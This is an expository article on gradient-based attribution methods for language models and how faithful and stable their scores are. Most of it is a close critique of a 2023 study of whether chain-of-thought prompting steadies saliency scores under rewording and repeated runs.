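How the difference is divided among the inputs still depends on the path. Suppose the output is the product of two inputs that both go from 0 to 1. On the straight path, each input scores ½. On a path that raises the first input and then the second, the first scores 0 and the second scores 1, because the output changes only while the second input rises. Several sets of mathematical requirements single out the straight path, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, notes that each set fixes the path in advance.

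The choice of baseline can also change the scores dramatically, according to the Bau Lab page, which lists zeros, padding tokens, average embeddings and unrelated text as options. Most points on the straight path from the baseline to the input don't correspond to any real word. A 2024 variant, uniform discretized integrated gradients, uses a path that stays closer to the embeddings of actual words.

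Integrated gradients also takes far more computation than a plain gradient, because the model has to run at every point on the path, usually dozens of times or more. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* that explaining one 5,000-token response can take over ten hours. In their experiments, integrated gradients ran out of memory on most samples.

*DeltaTrace* avoids the path by running the model only twice, once on the original prompt and once with the tokens under study masked. At each operation inside the model, it replaces the slope at the original input with the slope of the line joining the two runs. For the function that levels off at 1, that line rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 2, so its slope is ½ and the score is again 1. Where two inputs multiply each other, Liang and colleagues split their joint effect equally. A single backward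 pass then produces scores that add up exactly to the measured difference in log-probability.

SmoothGrad deals with a different fault, which is that the slope of a complicated function can swing widely between nearby points even where the function itself hardly changes. For example, *x* + 0.1 sin(100*x*) is never more than 0.1 away from *x*, but its slope is 11 at *x* = 0 and −9 at *x* = 0.031. In image classifiers, where researchers first used saliency scores, such swings made the saliency maps noisy. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results. In the example above, noise spread over several periods of the sine wave brings the average slope close to 1, the slope of the overall trend.

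Averaging over noisy copies of the input can correct for saturation only if the noise is large enough to move some copies onto the sloping part of the function. At *x* = 2 on the function that levels off at 1, noise of around 0.1 leaves every copy on the flat part, so the score stays at zero.

### Influence on the whole distribution

The scores so far explain one token or one pair of tokens. When many continuations are plausible, as in translation, explaining only the word the model chose can miss what shaped the range of options. *Jacobian Scopes* extends gradient attribution to the whole probability distribution.

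Just before a language model computes its logits, it holds a list of numbers *y*, its final hidden state. Each logit is a weighted sum of these numbers, with one row of weights, *w*, for each token in the vocabulary. Liu and colleagues collect the slopes of *y* with respect to the embedding of input token *t* in a matrix *J*ₜ. They then choose a direction *v* in the space of hidden states and define the influence of the token as

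*S*ₜ = ‖*v*ᵀ*J*ₜ‖₂.

This is the largest shift along *v* that a small change of fixed length in the embedding can cause, per unit of that length. One backward pass is enough to compute it for all tokens. Three choices of *v* give three scores:

- Semantic Scope uses the row of weights for the target token. The result is the gradient norm of that token's logit, with ordinary length in place of the sum of absolute values.
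- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small shift of *y* changes the whole distribution most.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of *y* itself. Lengthening *y* without turning it multiplies all the logits by the same factor and concentrates the probability on fewer tokens, so this score reflects influence on the model's confidence.

Fisher Scope uses the curvature of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the change between two distributions, because the divergence's slope at the unchanged input is zero for every token. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, so it is at its minimum when the input is unchanged. Liu and colleagues can calculate the curvature from the logits and the weights without running the model again.

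For a question with two possible answers, Fisher Scope reduces to the contrastive score. If only "no" and "yes" have any appreciable probability, the distribution can change only through the gap between their logits. Fisher Scope's direction is then *w*ₙₒ − *w*ᵧₑₛ, and its score is the L2 norm of the contrastive gradient divided by a constant. The two methods would therefore rank the tokens identically on the coin question. They differ on open-ended text, where Fisher Scope does not require a foil.

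### Erasure and the deletion test

The most direct way to measure a token's influence is erasure, which means replacing the token's embedding with zeros, rerunning the model and recording how far the target's logit falls. Suppose erasing "not" from the coin question lowers the logit for the target, "no", from 5.1 to 4.9 and raises the logit for the foil, "yes", from 5.0 to 5.3. The plain erasure score of "not" is 0.2. The contrastive score subtracts the fall in the foil's logit, here −0.3, to give 0.5. Gradient × input approximates the plain erasure score without rerunning the model for each token.

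A deletion test checks scores from any attribution method by removing the highest-scored tokens first and recording how quickly the model's probability for its original output falls. A fast fall is evidence that the scores are faithful, meaning that they agree with what the model depends on. This inference has weaknesses, partly because text with missing tokens is unlike what the model normally reads.

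Liu and colleagues ran such a test on six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. They zeroed the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and combined the resulting changes in the log-probability of the correct next word into one score. The table shows this score for three of the models on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word is predictable only from the wider context. More negative scores are better.

| Method | LLaMA-3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma-3 4B |
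|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.23 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.69 | −1.39 | −1.50 |
| Gradient × input | −1.12 | −1.39 | −1.70 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.16 | −1.34 | −1.78 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.17 | −1.55 | −1.78 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.17 | −1.41 | −1.81 |

The best of the new scores significantly beat the better of the two older methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but most of the margins were small compared with the gap between any of these methods and a random order. Integrated gradients never did better than plain gradient × input on these three models, despite requiring more computation. Completeness guarantees that its scores add up to the effect of removing everything, but this test removes only the top few tokens. Integrated gradients came first on German-to-English translation with Gemma-3 4B.

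Two other summaries of the deletion test, RISE and MAS, are common in work on reasoning models. RISE, named after *RISE* (2018), a paper on explaining image classifiers, is the area under the curve as tokens are removed. A smaller area is better, because a good ranking makes the curve drop early. Pan and colleagues adapted the test to long texts by masking the input in 20 steps of 5% and scoring the model's original reasoning and answer after each step. Some studies, such as *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) on models that reason about images, also run the test in reverse. They restore the highest-scored tokens first, so a larger area is better.

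RISE depends only on the order of the scores. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, argued that a token's score should also be proportional to its effect, and proposed MAS to check this. At each step, MAS compares how much of the model's response remains, on a scale from 1 for the full input to 0 for a fully masked one, with the share of total attribution that belongs to the tokens still unmasked. It adds the gap between them to the curve as a penalty before calculating the area.

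For example, suppose four tokens have scores of 6, 2, 1 and 1, and a second method gives each of them 5 points more.

| Tokens removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response remaining | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Attribution remaining, scores 6, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Attribution remaining, scores 11, 7, 6, 6 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |

Both methods remove the tokens in the same order, so both have a RISE of 0.325. The first has a MAS of 0.35 because its scores nearly match the response, while the second has a MAS of 0.43 because its scores are too high for tokens that matter little. Multiplying all the scores by ten would change neither measure.

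Pan and colleagues' printed formula for MAS uses the share of attribution already removed, which would penalise even perfectly proportional scores. This is probably a mistake, since Liang and colleagues used the same released test and describe it as using the remaining share.

RISE and MAS values are comparable only when the model, texts and masking method are the same. On mathematics problems, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports a RISE of 0.204 for integrated gradients on Qwen 3 8B and 0.429 on Llama 3 8B. The models may differ in how quickly their probabilities fall when tokens are masked, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the method is less faithful on Llama.

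Recovery rate is the share of evidence tokens that a method ranks among the top 10% of input tokens. Measuring it doesn't involve removing anything, but researchers must know which tokens contain the evidence, for example because they planted a sentence such as "The special magic number for X is Y" in a long, unrelated text. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens with 40 evidence tokens, a method that places 30 of them in its top 100 has a recovery rate of 75%. If the evidence makes up more than a tenth of the prompt, even a perfect method cannot reach 100%.

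Recovery rate and RISE can favour different methods. Liang and colleagues compared *DeltaTrace* with FlashTrace, which Pan and colleagues designed for long traces, on a task where Qwen3-8B had to retrieve four planted numbers. *DeltaTrace* had the better recovery rate, 47.2% against 39.6%, but the worse RISE, 0.145 against 0.113. The settings may explain part of the disagreement, since FlashTrace used three tracing steps for recovery and one for RISE. The measures also differ because recovery compares the scores with the planted evidence, while RISE compares them with the change in the model's output when tokens are removed.

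## What did the 2023 study of chain-of-thought saliency find?

In 2023, Wu and four colleagues at Harvard used gradient scores to test whether chain-of-thought prompting changes how a model treats the words of a question. They presented the work as a poster at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Under chain-of-thought prompting, the scores of important question words became smaller and varied less between two wordings of the questions and between repeated runs. The number of correct answers did not become correspondingly more stable.

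The researchers used gradients because a model's written reasoning can mislead. Earlier experiments had found that chain-of-thought prompting kept 80 to 90% of its benefit even with incorrect reasoning steps. The researchers could also compute saliency scores whether or not the written reasoning made sense, which was useful with models this small.

### Models, questions and prompts

The study used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). All three are far smaller than the roughly 100 billion parameters at which chain-of-thought prompting improved accuracy in 2022. Wu and colleagues lacked the computing power for larger models. They argued that chain-of-thought prompting might still change how a small model processes a question, even if its answers don't improve.

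They used 50 questions from each of four datasets and marked the relevant tokens in each question by hand.

| Dataset | Task | Choice of questions | Examples of relevant tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | judge whether an excerpt from a film review is positive or negative | 25 of each kind, at least 10 tokens long | "bland", "dentist", "waiting" |
| CoinFlip | say whether a coin still has the same side up after two people flip it or leave it | written by hand from one template | "heads", "tails", "up", "does", "not", "flip", "flips" |
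| GSM8K | solve a grade-school word problem | at most 200 characters long | "10", "twice", "total" |
| CSQA | choose one of five answers to a commonsense question | random sample | "small", "door", "canned", "goods" |

For GSM8K, the relevant tokens were mostly numbers and words for operations on them. For SST and CSQA, the researchers had no firm rule and used their own judgement. The published lists contain some mistakes. For a problem about Harold, who sleeps for 10 hours and works 2 hours less than that, the list includes "5", "3" and "twice", which aren't in the problem, and omits the 10.

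The standard and chain-of-thought prompts for each dataset used the same eight example questions, although the appendix prints only seven for CSQA. In one CSQA example, the question is what a fox was looking for in the forest. The reasoning says that only "natural habitat" fits, but the answer given is the letter for "hen house".

Wu and colleagues located the final answer in the model's response and scored every token before it, including those in the chain of thought. They used the gradient norm, gradient × input and the contrastive version of each. They explained only the first token of longer answers and left out questions the model didn't answer.

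The foil for the contrastive scores was the opposite answer on SST and CoinFlip. On GSM8K and CSQA it was the correct answer, so a contrastive score existed only when the model was wrong.

Explaining only the first token of an answer can fail when two different numbers start with the same token. In one GSM8K problem, Marilyn's record sold 10 times as many copies as Harald's, and together they sold 88,000, so Harald's sold 8,000. A model that divides by 10 instead of 11 will answer 8,800. If the numbers are written with commas, both start with the token "8", so the target and the foil would be the same and every contrastive score would be zero.

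### Experiment 1: smaller scores for relevant tokens

On GPT-J, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the average score of the relevant tokens in all four datasets and by all four methods. Wu and colleagues had expected it to raise these scores. The average fell even on SST, where chain-of-thought prompting improved the answers. The averages ignore whether a score is positive or negative, and the paper gives them only as plots.

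The two smaller models also had lower scores under chain-of-thought prompting, most visibly on CoinFlip and GSM8K, where the scores varied less.

The fall in saliency scores extended beyond the words relevant to the answer. Across every dataset and model, standard prompting produced more very high scores than chain-of-thought prompting among all the tokens of the question and response.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the scores become diluted because the model may have to spread its attention over more tokens. The model adds its own reasoning trace, and the chain-of-thought prompt is itself longer. The worked example about Maybelle and Shalonda has 25 words in the standard prompt and 61 in the chain-of-thought prompt.

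Dilution is plausible, but the study did not test it, which it could have done by padding the standard prompt with filler to the length of the chain-of-thought prompt. Adding tokens also does not automatically lower the scores of the others, because gradient scores do not have to add up to a fixed total.

For one SST question on GPT-J, the tokens just before the answer had the highest scores with standard prompting. With chain-of-thought prompting, all the scores were lower, but earlier tokens mattered relatively more, so some of the influence may have shifted to them. The word "positively" stood out by both versions of the gradient norm. Wu and colleagues read this as a sign that the model was using more relevant text.

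The word "positively" comes from the reasoning in the examples, which describes a phrase as "positively connotated" before giving the answer "positive". Unsurprisingly, "positively" helps a model produce "positive" a few words later. The high score shows that the written reasoning influenced the answer, but not that the model relied more on the review itself.

### Experiment 2: original and reworded questions

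For the second experiment, Wu and colleagues rewrote all 50 CoinFlip and all 50 GSM8K questions by hand. They changed the sentence structure but kept the meaning and most of the vocabulary. Some changes were small, such as "Jamie does flip the coin" for "Jamie flips the coin". Others merged two sentences into one, as in "Both Spencer and Reuben flip the coin", or reordered the facts of a word problem.

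A few rewrites also corrected mistakes in the original problems. One gives the combined age of Peter, Paul and Jean and then refers to John, while the reworded version says John throughout. Another counts the "bumps" of a herd of camels, which become "humps" in the rewrite. A model could reasonably treat these versions differently.

The appendix contains separate prompts for the reworded datasets, in which the worked examples have reworded questions but the same reasoning and answers. The experiment therefore compared prompts that differed in their example questions as well as in the question being tested.

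On GSM8K with standard prompting, GPT-J's average scores for the relevant tokens differed greatly between the original and reworded questions. With chain-of-thought prompting, they were nearly the same. The pattern also appeared for GPT-J on CoinFlip, for GPT-2 XL on both datasets, and for GPT-Neo on GSM8K. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not quite hold for GPT-Neo on CoinFlip. Five of the six combinations of model and dataset therefore support their hypothesis.

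Chain-of-thought prompting had already made the scores smaller, however, so smaller differences between them do not by themselves show a steadier pattern of influence.

The experiment also compared scores across whole datasets rather than between the two versions of each question. Suppose rewording raises the score of "not" from 2 to 4 in one question and lowers it from 4 to 2 in another. The average is 3 before and after rewording, even though both scores changed. Such changes could cancel out under either kind of prompt, and the published plots cannot show how often they did.

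The choice of tokens adds another complication. Wu and colleagues intended to compare tokens that occur in both versions, and they fixed the lists before running the models, which prevented them from choosing tokens to suit the results. But the lists do not always match the text:

- One problem asks how old Jerry will be "in 3 years", and the rewrite says "In three years". The list for both versions contains "three" but not "3", so the same fact counts only in the rewrite.
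- Four reworded CoinFlip questions use "doesn't" instead of "does not". The models' tokenizer splits this word into "doesn" and "t", with an apostrophe, and neither part is on the CoinFlip list. If the researchers applied the list as printed, they left out the negation in these four questions.

Mismatches like these affect both standard and chain-of-thought prompting, so they probably do not explain the difference between the two. But they make the average scores a less exact measure of the effect of rewording.

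### Experiment 3: repeated runs of the same question

The third experiment left the questions unchanged and varied the output. Wu and colleagues chose five questions from each dataset and ran each 20 times per prompt and model, drawing every token at random from the 10 most likely ones. They preferred short or obvious questions so that the small models would not fail simply because they misread the text. They plotted the scores of the relevant tokens for one question per dataset.

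The clearest result was again on GSM8K. Under all four methods, each relevant token's scores on GPT-J were much closer together with chain-of-thought prompting than with standard prompting. The same difference appeared on GPT-2 XL, apart from a few outliers, and more weakly on GPT-Neo.

The results for the other datasets are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues describe the chain-of-thought scores on CoinFlip as tightly grouped for all three models, but do not say that the groups were tighter than under standard prompting. They do not mention tight groups when discussing GPT-J's plots for CSQA and SST. They point out that standard prompting might produce less spread on these datasets because they have so few possible answers.

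The coin question shows how strong this effect can be. Under standard prompting, the model normally writes "The answer is" and then "yes" or "no". The text before the answer is the same in every run, so the plain gradient norm can give each question token only two scores, one for "yes" and one for "no". The contrastive norm can give it only one, because swapping the target and the foil only reverses the sign of the gradient. All 20 of a token's contrastive scores would then be identical, so chain-of-thought prompting could not make them vary less.

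GSM8K allows a fairer comparison because the models gave many different answers under standard prompting too. The table shows the number of distinct outputs in 20 runs, averaged over the five questions in each dataset.

| Dataset | GPT-2 XL, standard | GPT-2 XL, chain of thought | GPT-Neo, standard | GPT-Neo, chain of thought | GPT-J, standard | GPT-J, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
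| CoinFlip | 2.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 11.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| CSQA | 5.8 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 14.8 | 5.2 | 16.0 |
| GSM8K | 11.2 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 15.4 | 12.4 | 15.6 |
| SST | 2.2 | 15.4 | 2.2 | 14.2 | 2.2 | 15.8 |

Some averages exceed the number of permitted answers because the models occasionally wrote "B" instead of "(B)" on CSQA or "neutral" on SST.

Wu and colleagues find it striking that the scores stayed close together although chain-of-thought prompting usually produced more distinct outputs. But they count distinct outputs differently for the two kinds of prompting. For standard prompting, an output is distinct if its final answer is new. For chain-of-thought prompting, a new trace is enough, so 20 runs that all end in "no" could count as 20 distinct outputs.

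If most of the traces led to the same answer, the gradients would be computed for the same token each time, and the scores should vary less. The counts do not show how often this happened, or whether reasoning made the final answers more or less consistent between runs. The experiment could easily have measured that consistency.

### Whether the answers became steadier

Wu and colleagues suggest that treating the question more steadily may lead a model to "more consistently accurate answers", and the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) repeats the suggestion. The accuracy figures in Wu and colleagues' study, which count correct answers out of 50, offer little support for it.

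| Model | Prompt | CSQA | SST | CoinFlip, original | CoinFlip, reworded | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | standard | 10 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 1 | 2 |
| | chain of thought | 9 | 38 | 25 | 25 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-Neo | standard | 13 | 25 | 35 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| | chain of thought | 11 | 34 | 29 | 36 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-J | standard | 16 | 25 | 37 | 37 | 1 | 1 |
| | chain of thought | 19 | 32 | 37 | 35 | 2 | 3 |

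Random guessing would give about 10 correct answers on CSQA and 25 on SST or CoinFlip, where the two possible answers are equally common. With standard prompting, all three models therefore scored at about chance on SST. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the SST scores of GPT-J from 25 to 32, GPT-Neo from 25 to 34 and GPT-2 XL from 26 to 38, but brought no such general improvement on the other datasets.

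On GSM8K, no model solved more than three of the 50 problems, whichever prompt or wording was used. GSM8K also had the clearest results in the second and third experiments, so the steadier scores there were almost all computed for wrong answers. These scores may still show something about how the prompt affects a model, but they provide little evidence about how a model handles a problem it can solve.

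Rewording had mixed effects on the number of correct answers. On CoinFlip, GPT-Neo's total fell from 35 to 27 with standard prompting and rose by a similar amount, from 29 to 36, with chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-2 XL's total rose by eight with standard prompting and stayed the same with chain-of-thought prompting, which fits the hypothesis. Contrary to the hypothesis, GPT-J's total stayed the same with standard prompting and fell by two with chain-of-thought prompting. On GSM8K, all three models' totals changed more with chain-of-thought prompting, but only by one or two problems.

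The total number of correct answers changed less under chain-of-thought prompting in two of the six combinations of model and dataset, and more in the other four. GPT-J's attributions on CoinFlip were steadier with chain-of-thought prompting, but its total of correct answers was not.

Even these totals do not measure answer robustness, because gains and losses can cancel out. Between 8 and 38 questions could have changed between right and wrong when GPT-Neo's total fell from 35 to 27, and between 7 and 35 when it rose from 29 to 36. The paper does not list the answers to individual questions, so readers cannot tell which prompt produced fewer changes. The study measured attribution stability, and its accuracy figures do not show whether answer robustness improved.

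Wu and colleagues also read GPT-J's traces for CSQA and SST and compared them with the final answers.

| | CSQA | SST |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning, correct answer | 16 | 30 |
| Correct reasoning, wrong answer | 7 | 8 |
| Incorrect reasoning, correct answer | 3 | 2 |
| Incorrect reasoning, wrong answer | 24 | 10 |

In one CSQA example, GPT-J was asked where people keep canned goods behind a small door. It correctly wrote that only "cupboard" fitted, but then gave the letter for "kitchen". CSQA reasoning counted as correct if it mentioned the right option anywhere. GPT-J did this in 23 traces, but chose a different option in 7 of them.

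The standard for SST was even looser. A trace counted as correct reasoning if it picked out the words that conveyed the review's sentiment, even if it misjudged them. For example, GPT-J called the phrase "visually bland" positive and concluded that the review was positive, and this still counted as correct reasoning with a wrong answer. The table therefore overstates how well the model reasoned, but it does show that GPT-J could find the relevant words and still give the wrong answer.

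### Stated limits and larger models

Wu and colleagues recommend repeating the study with more questions and datasets. They also suggest identifying relevant tokens more systematically, for example with language-processing software or paid online workers, who could also write the rewordings. Because their four methods gave significantly different values, they advise checking the results with other interpretability tools.

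The study's most important limitation is the size of its models. Wu and colleagues propose testing larger models next, since chain-of-thought prompting works much better on them. No one appears to have published a replication on larger models. Some later studies use similar methods or ask a related question, but none compares attributions for original and reworded questions with and without reasoning.

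Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, applied the same kinds of gradient score to models of up to 27 billion parameters. Their prompts contained several examples of a rule, only one of which showed which rule applied. For instance, changing "saw, 2" to "saw, 4" could mean adding two or doubling, but changing "which, 1" to "which, 3" can only mean adding two. A good attribution method should give this decisive example a high score.

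When a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model reasoned step by step, the gradient norm ranked the decisive example first in 12.4% of cases (10% by chance) and among the top two in 37.6% (20% by chance). Every method did worse than in the main tests, which did not use reasoning, although those tests used a different version of the model. Gradient methods also tended to do worse on larger models, so anyone replicating the 2023 study would first have to check that its scores still identify the words that matter.

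Ye and colleagues also measured the share of attribution that went to the trace. It was 23.0% by gradient × input, 35.4% by the gradient norm and 82.1% by erasure. The trace can receive much of the attribution, which is compatible with the dilution hypothesis, but the share depends heavily on the method.

*How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (Lu, Schuff and Gurevych, 2023) examined the answers themselves, altering parts of each input and recording the share of a model's answers that differed from its most common one. Across GPT-3.5, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and Flan-T5-11B, this share averaged 22.6% with a plain instruction and 27.0% with chain-of-thought prompting. The share rose for all three models, while average accuracy increased from 71.1% to 72.9%.

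If chain-of-thought prompting made answers more robust, one would expect the opposite result. But unlike rewordings, the alterations did not have to preserve the input's meaning, so some of the changed answers may have been right. A model that reasons more carefully could therefore change its answer more often.

*What Really Counts?* (2025), a study of attribution in multilingual chain-of-thought reasoning, has the same difficulty. It reports that adding negations and distracting sentences reduced both accuracy and the coherence of the attributions. But a negation can reverse the correct answer, so a model that handles it correctly should change both its answer and the words it relies on.

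## Are the scores steadier under rewording, or only smaller?

Chain-of-thought prompting made the saliency scores in the 2023 study smaller, and smaller scores differ less in absolute terms even when nothing else has changed. Suppose rewording a question raises a token's score from 4.0 to 6.0 under standard prompting and from 0.4 to 0.6 under chain-of-thought prompting. The first increase is ten times as large as the second, but both are increases of 50%.

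Wu and colleagues compared absolute scores, so a change of scale alone could have produced their result. They treat the "far smaller range" of the vertical axis in a chain-of-thought plot as further support for their conclusion, but the range would also be smaller if chain-of-thought prompting had divided every score by the same number.

They had predicted that the scores would have lower variance. Variance depends even more on scale because it uses squared differences, so dividing every score by ten divides the variance by 100. The same objection applies to their repeated runs, where they took tighter groups of scores as a sign of stability.

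### What the published plots can show

A reader could estimate the averages from the published plots and divide each reworded average by the original to get a rough relative change for each model and dataset. The plots cannot show whether the same tokens kept the highest scores.

For GPT-J on GSM8K, Wu and colleagues write that the scores "vary drastically" between wordings with standard prompting and are "relatively constant" with chain-of-thought prompting. If that holds for each plot on its own axis, the relative change fell too. However, in the captions for the other four supporting comparisons, they tell readers to allow for the different axes before comparing the gaps, so any contrast that appears only after this adjustment is in absolute scores.

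The one exception, GPT-Neo on CoinFlip, may count against the hypothesis more than it seems to. Chain-of-thought prompting clearly lowered the scores there, so if the difference in scores between wordings stayed about the same, it grew relative to the scores themselves.

The absolute size of the scores still matters. If a token's gradient norm falls from 4 to 0.4, the same small amount of noise in its embedding can move the logit only a tenth as far. A more confident answer would not by itself shrink the scores, because Wu and colleagues describe them as gradients of the logit, not of the log-probability.

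Lower sensitivity still isn't what they were looking for, which was that the model would "more consistently focus on relevant tokens". A model can become less sensitive to every word and still shift its focus whenever the wording changes. Lower sensitivity doesn't guarantee a steadier answer either, because the gap between the two answers' logits may have shrunk too.

### Averages and shared examples

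Dataset averages can hide opposite changes in individual questions, but the large shifts in the average under standard prompting probably had a cause that many questions shared. Random changes would rarely shift the average much. If the scores for 50 questions each moved up or down by 2 at random, the average would typically move by only about 2/√50, or 0.28.

Rewording the worked examples is one possible cause. The same eight examples came before all 50 questions in a dataset, so if the new wording generally raised or lowered the scores, the effect would not average out across the questions.

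Rewording the examples is defensible because it keeps their style close to the test question's, and both kinds of prompt received the same new example questions. However, the reasoning in the chain-of-thought examples stayed the same, so the new questions made up a much larger part of the standard prompt than of the chain-of-thought prompt. The table gives the word counts for CoinFlip, where the example questions happen to have the same total length before and after rewording.

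| | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the example questions, which changed | 164 | 164 |
| Words in the example answers, which stayed the same | 32 | 324 |
| Share of words in the unchanged answers | 16% | 66% |

The chain-of-thought scores might therefore have been steadier simply because more of the prompt stayed the same. The fixed reasoning also gives the model a template. A model that follows it will write "The coin was flipped by Dayton" for either version of the coin question, so even the text it generates before the answer may be identical.

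A supporter of the 2023 conclusion could reply that chain-of-thought prompting works by adding text that does not depend on how the question is phrased, and that the prompt has succeeded if this text steadies the scores. The number of rewritten words was also the same under both kinds of prompt. This is a fair defence of the prompt as a practical tool, but it leaves open whether the reasoning matters or whether any fixed text of the same length would have the same effect. The padded standard prompt that could test for dilution would also help separate these explanations.

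The effect of the reworded examples would be even easier to isolate. For each kind of prompt, researchers could run both versions of every test question with the original examples and again with the reworded ones. They could then measure the effect of rewording the question by keeping the examples the same, and the effect of rewording the examples by keeping the question the same.

GSM8K would need extra care because a few of its rewritten examples differ from the originals in more than style. One original says workers installed computers "from monday to thursday", and the rewrite says "Over four days". The reasoning in both prompts refers to 4 days, which the reader of the original has to work out. Another rewrite mentions the sister's chocolates before Leah's, while the reasoning still starts with Leah's.

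### Measures that do not depend on scale

A scale-free measure does not change when every score is multiplied by the same number. The table shows invented scores for five tokens in the two versions of the coin question.

| Token | Original | Reworded | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "flips" | 5 | 4 | −20% |
| "not" | 4 | 6 | +50% |
| "heads" | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| "does" | 2 | 1 | −50% |
| "up" | 1 | 2 | +100% |
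| Average score | 3.0 | 3.2 | +7% |

Relative change is the difference between the two scores divided by the original score. The five tokens' scores changed by 44% on average, ignoring sign, although the average score rose by only 7%. Dividing all the scores by ten would not change either percentage. However, relative change exaggerates movements in very small scores. Here, "up" has the lowest original score and the largest percentage change.

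Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, built a stability measure on relative change. If *e* and *e*′ are the lists of scores for an input *x* and a slightly altered input *x*′, the measure is the largest value, over many alterations, of

‖(*e* − *e*′) / *e*‖ / ‖(*x* − *x*′) / *x*‖,

where the divisions inside the bars work entry by entry. A higher value means less stable scores. The published formula also sets a minimum for the denominator, to avoid division by zero. Agarwal and colleagues chose relative over absolute differences because attribution methods produce scores of very different sizes. The same reasoning applies to two prompts that produce scores of different sizes. Himabindu Lakkaraju, a co-author of the 2023 study, also co-wrote this earlier paper.

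The formula can't be applied directly to rewording, because sentences of different lengths can't be subtracted entry by entry. But the 2023 study used the same pairs of test questions with both kinds of prompt, so the size of the change to the question is the same for both, and comparing the numerators is enough.

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It can summarise any number of scores for one token, so it suits experiments with many wordings or repeated runs. For "not", the scores 4 and 6 have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, so the coefficient is 0.20. Scores of 0.4 and 0.6 give the same result. Unlike relative change, the coefficient is the same whether a score doubles or halves, so "does" and "up" both have a coefficient of 0.33. The average for the five tokens is 0.20. The coefficient becomes unreliable for gradient × input when a token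 has both positive and negative scores, because their mean can be close to zero.

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the tokens. It is 1 when the order is the same and −1 when it is reversed. With no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a token's two ranks and *n* is the number of tokens. In the example, "flips" and "not" swap first and second place, and "does" and "up" swap fourth and fifth. Four tokens each move by one place, so Σ*d*² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A swap at the bottom counts as much as a swap at the top, which is a drawback for long questions where many words have scores near zero.

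Top-*k* overlap compares only the highest-scored tokens. The top two tokens are "flips" and "not" in both wordings, so the overlap is 100% for *k* = 2. For *k* = 1 it is zero, because the highest-scored token changes from "flips" to "not". Some studies instead use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared tokens by the number that appear in either list. For *k* = 4, the lists share three tokens out of five, so the simple overlap is 75% and the Jaccard index is 60%. Either figure needs a baseline, because two random choices of four tokens from these five would have a simple overlap of 80% on average.

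These measures disagree when rewording doubles every score. The relative change is then 100%, but the rank correlation is still 1 and the top tokens are the same. The order of the scores is more informative than their size for a claim about which words the model focuses on. A compromise is to convert each score to a share of the total. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), which traces an AI agent's actions to earlier parts of its history, does this with gradient scores. In the example, the share of "not" rises from 4/15 (27%) to 6/16 (38%).

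Calculating shares requires choosing which text to include in the sum. If the sum includes the reasoning trace, the shares of the question's words will usually fall under chain-of-thought prompting simply because there is more text. A comparison of the two kinds of prompt should therefore sum over only the question.

Wu and colleagues could have calculated the rank correlation and the relative change for each pair of questions from the scores they already had.

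### Matching the words of two wordings

All of these calculations need pairs of scores, but rewording can leave some words without a counterpart. Researchers can first combine the scores of each word's fragments, so that "doesn't" gets one score even if the model splits it. They can then match words by their role in the question, pairing "3" with "three".

Repeated words also need a rule. When a relevant token occurred more than once in a question, Wu and colleagues kept the score with the largest magnitude in their plots of repeated runs. That rule works when the question stays the same, but in a comparison of two wordings it would favour the one with more repetitions, because each occurrence is another chance of a large score.

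Sometimes a word has no counterpart in the rewording, but its clause does. When "Ray does not flip the coin" becomes "but Ray does not", the second "flip" disappears. Suppose that "flip" scored 1 in the original and that the clause's other words, except "does" and "not", scored 0 in both versions. Using the table's scores for "does" and "not", the clause totals 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 in the original and 1 + 6 = 7 in the rewording. The score for "not" rose by 50%, but the clause's total did not change. Both descriptions are correct, because "not" now has to convey "not flip" by itself.

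This example also shows why some change in the scores may be appropriate. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) cites one definition of stability that requires explanations to change little when unimportant features change. The second "flip" mattered, so removing it may shift more of the influence to the remaining words.

Adding scores within a clause works best for gradient × input, because the total approximates the effect of scaling all the clause's embeddings by the same percentage. Adding gradient norms gives only an upper limit on the combined effect, because the individual effects may offset one another.

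A study should also compare scores only when the two wordings lead to the same answer. If a model answers 12 to the original problem and 15 to the rewording, the scores are for two different logits, and there is little reason to expect them to match. Agarwal and colleagues compare explanations only when the predicted class stays the same. Wu and colleagues compared each dataset as a whole, so their averages could include pairs with different answers. This matters most on GSM8K, where the models got almost every answer wrong. Excluding pairs with different answers removes the questions where the model was least robust, so a study should report how many it excluded.

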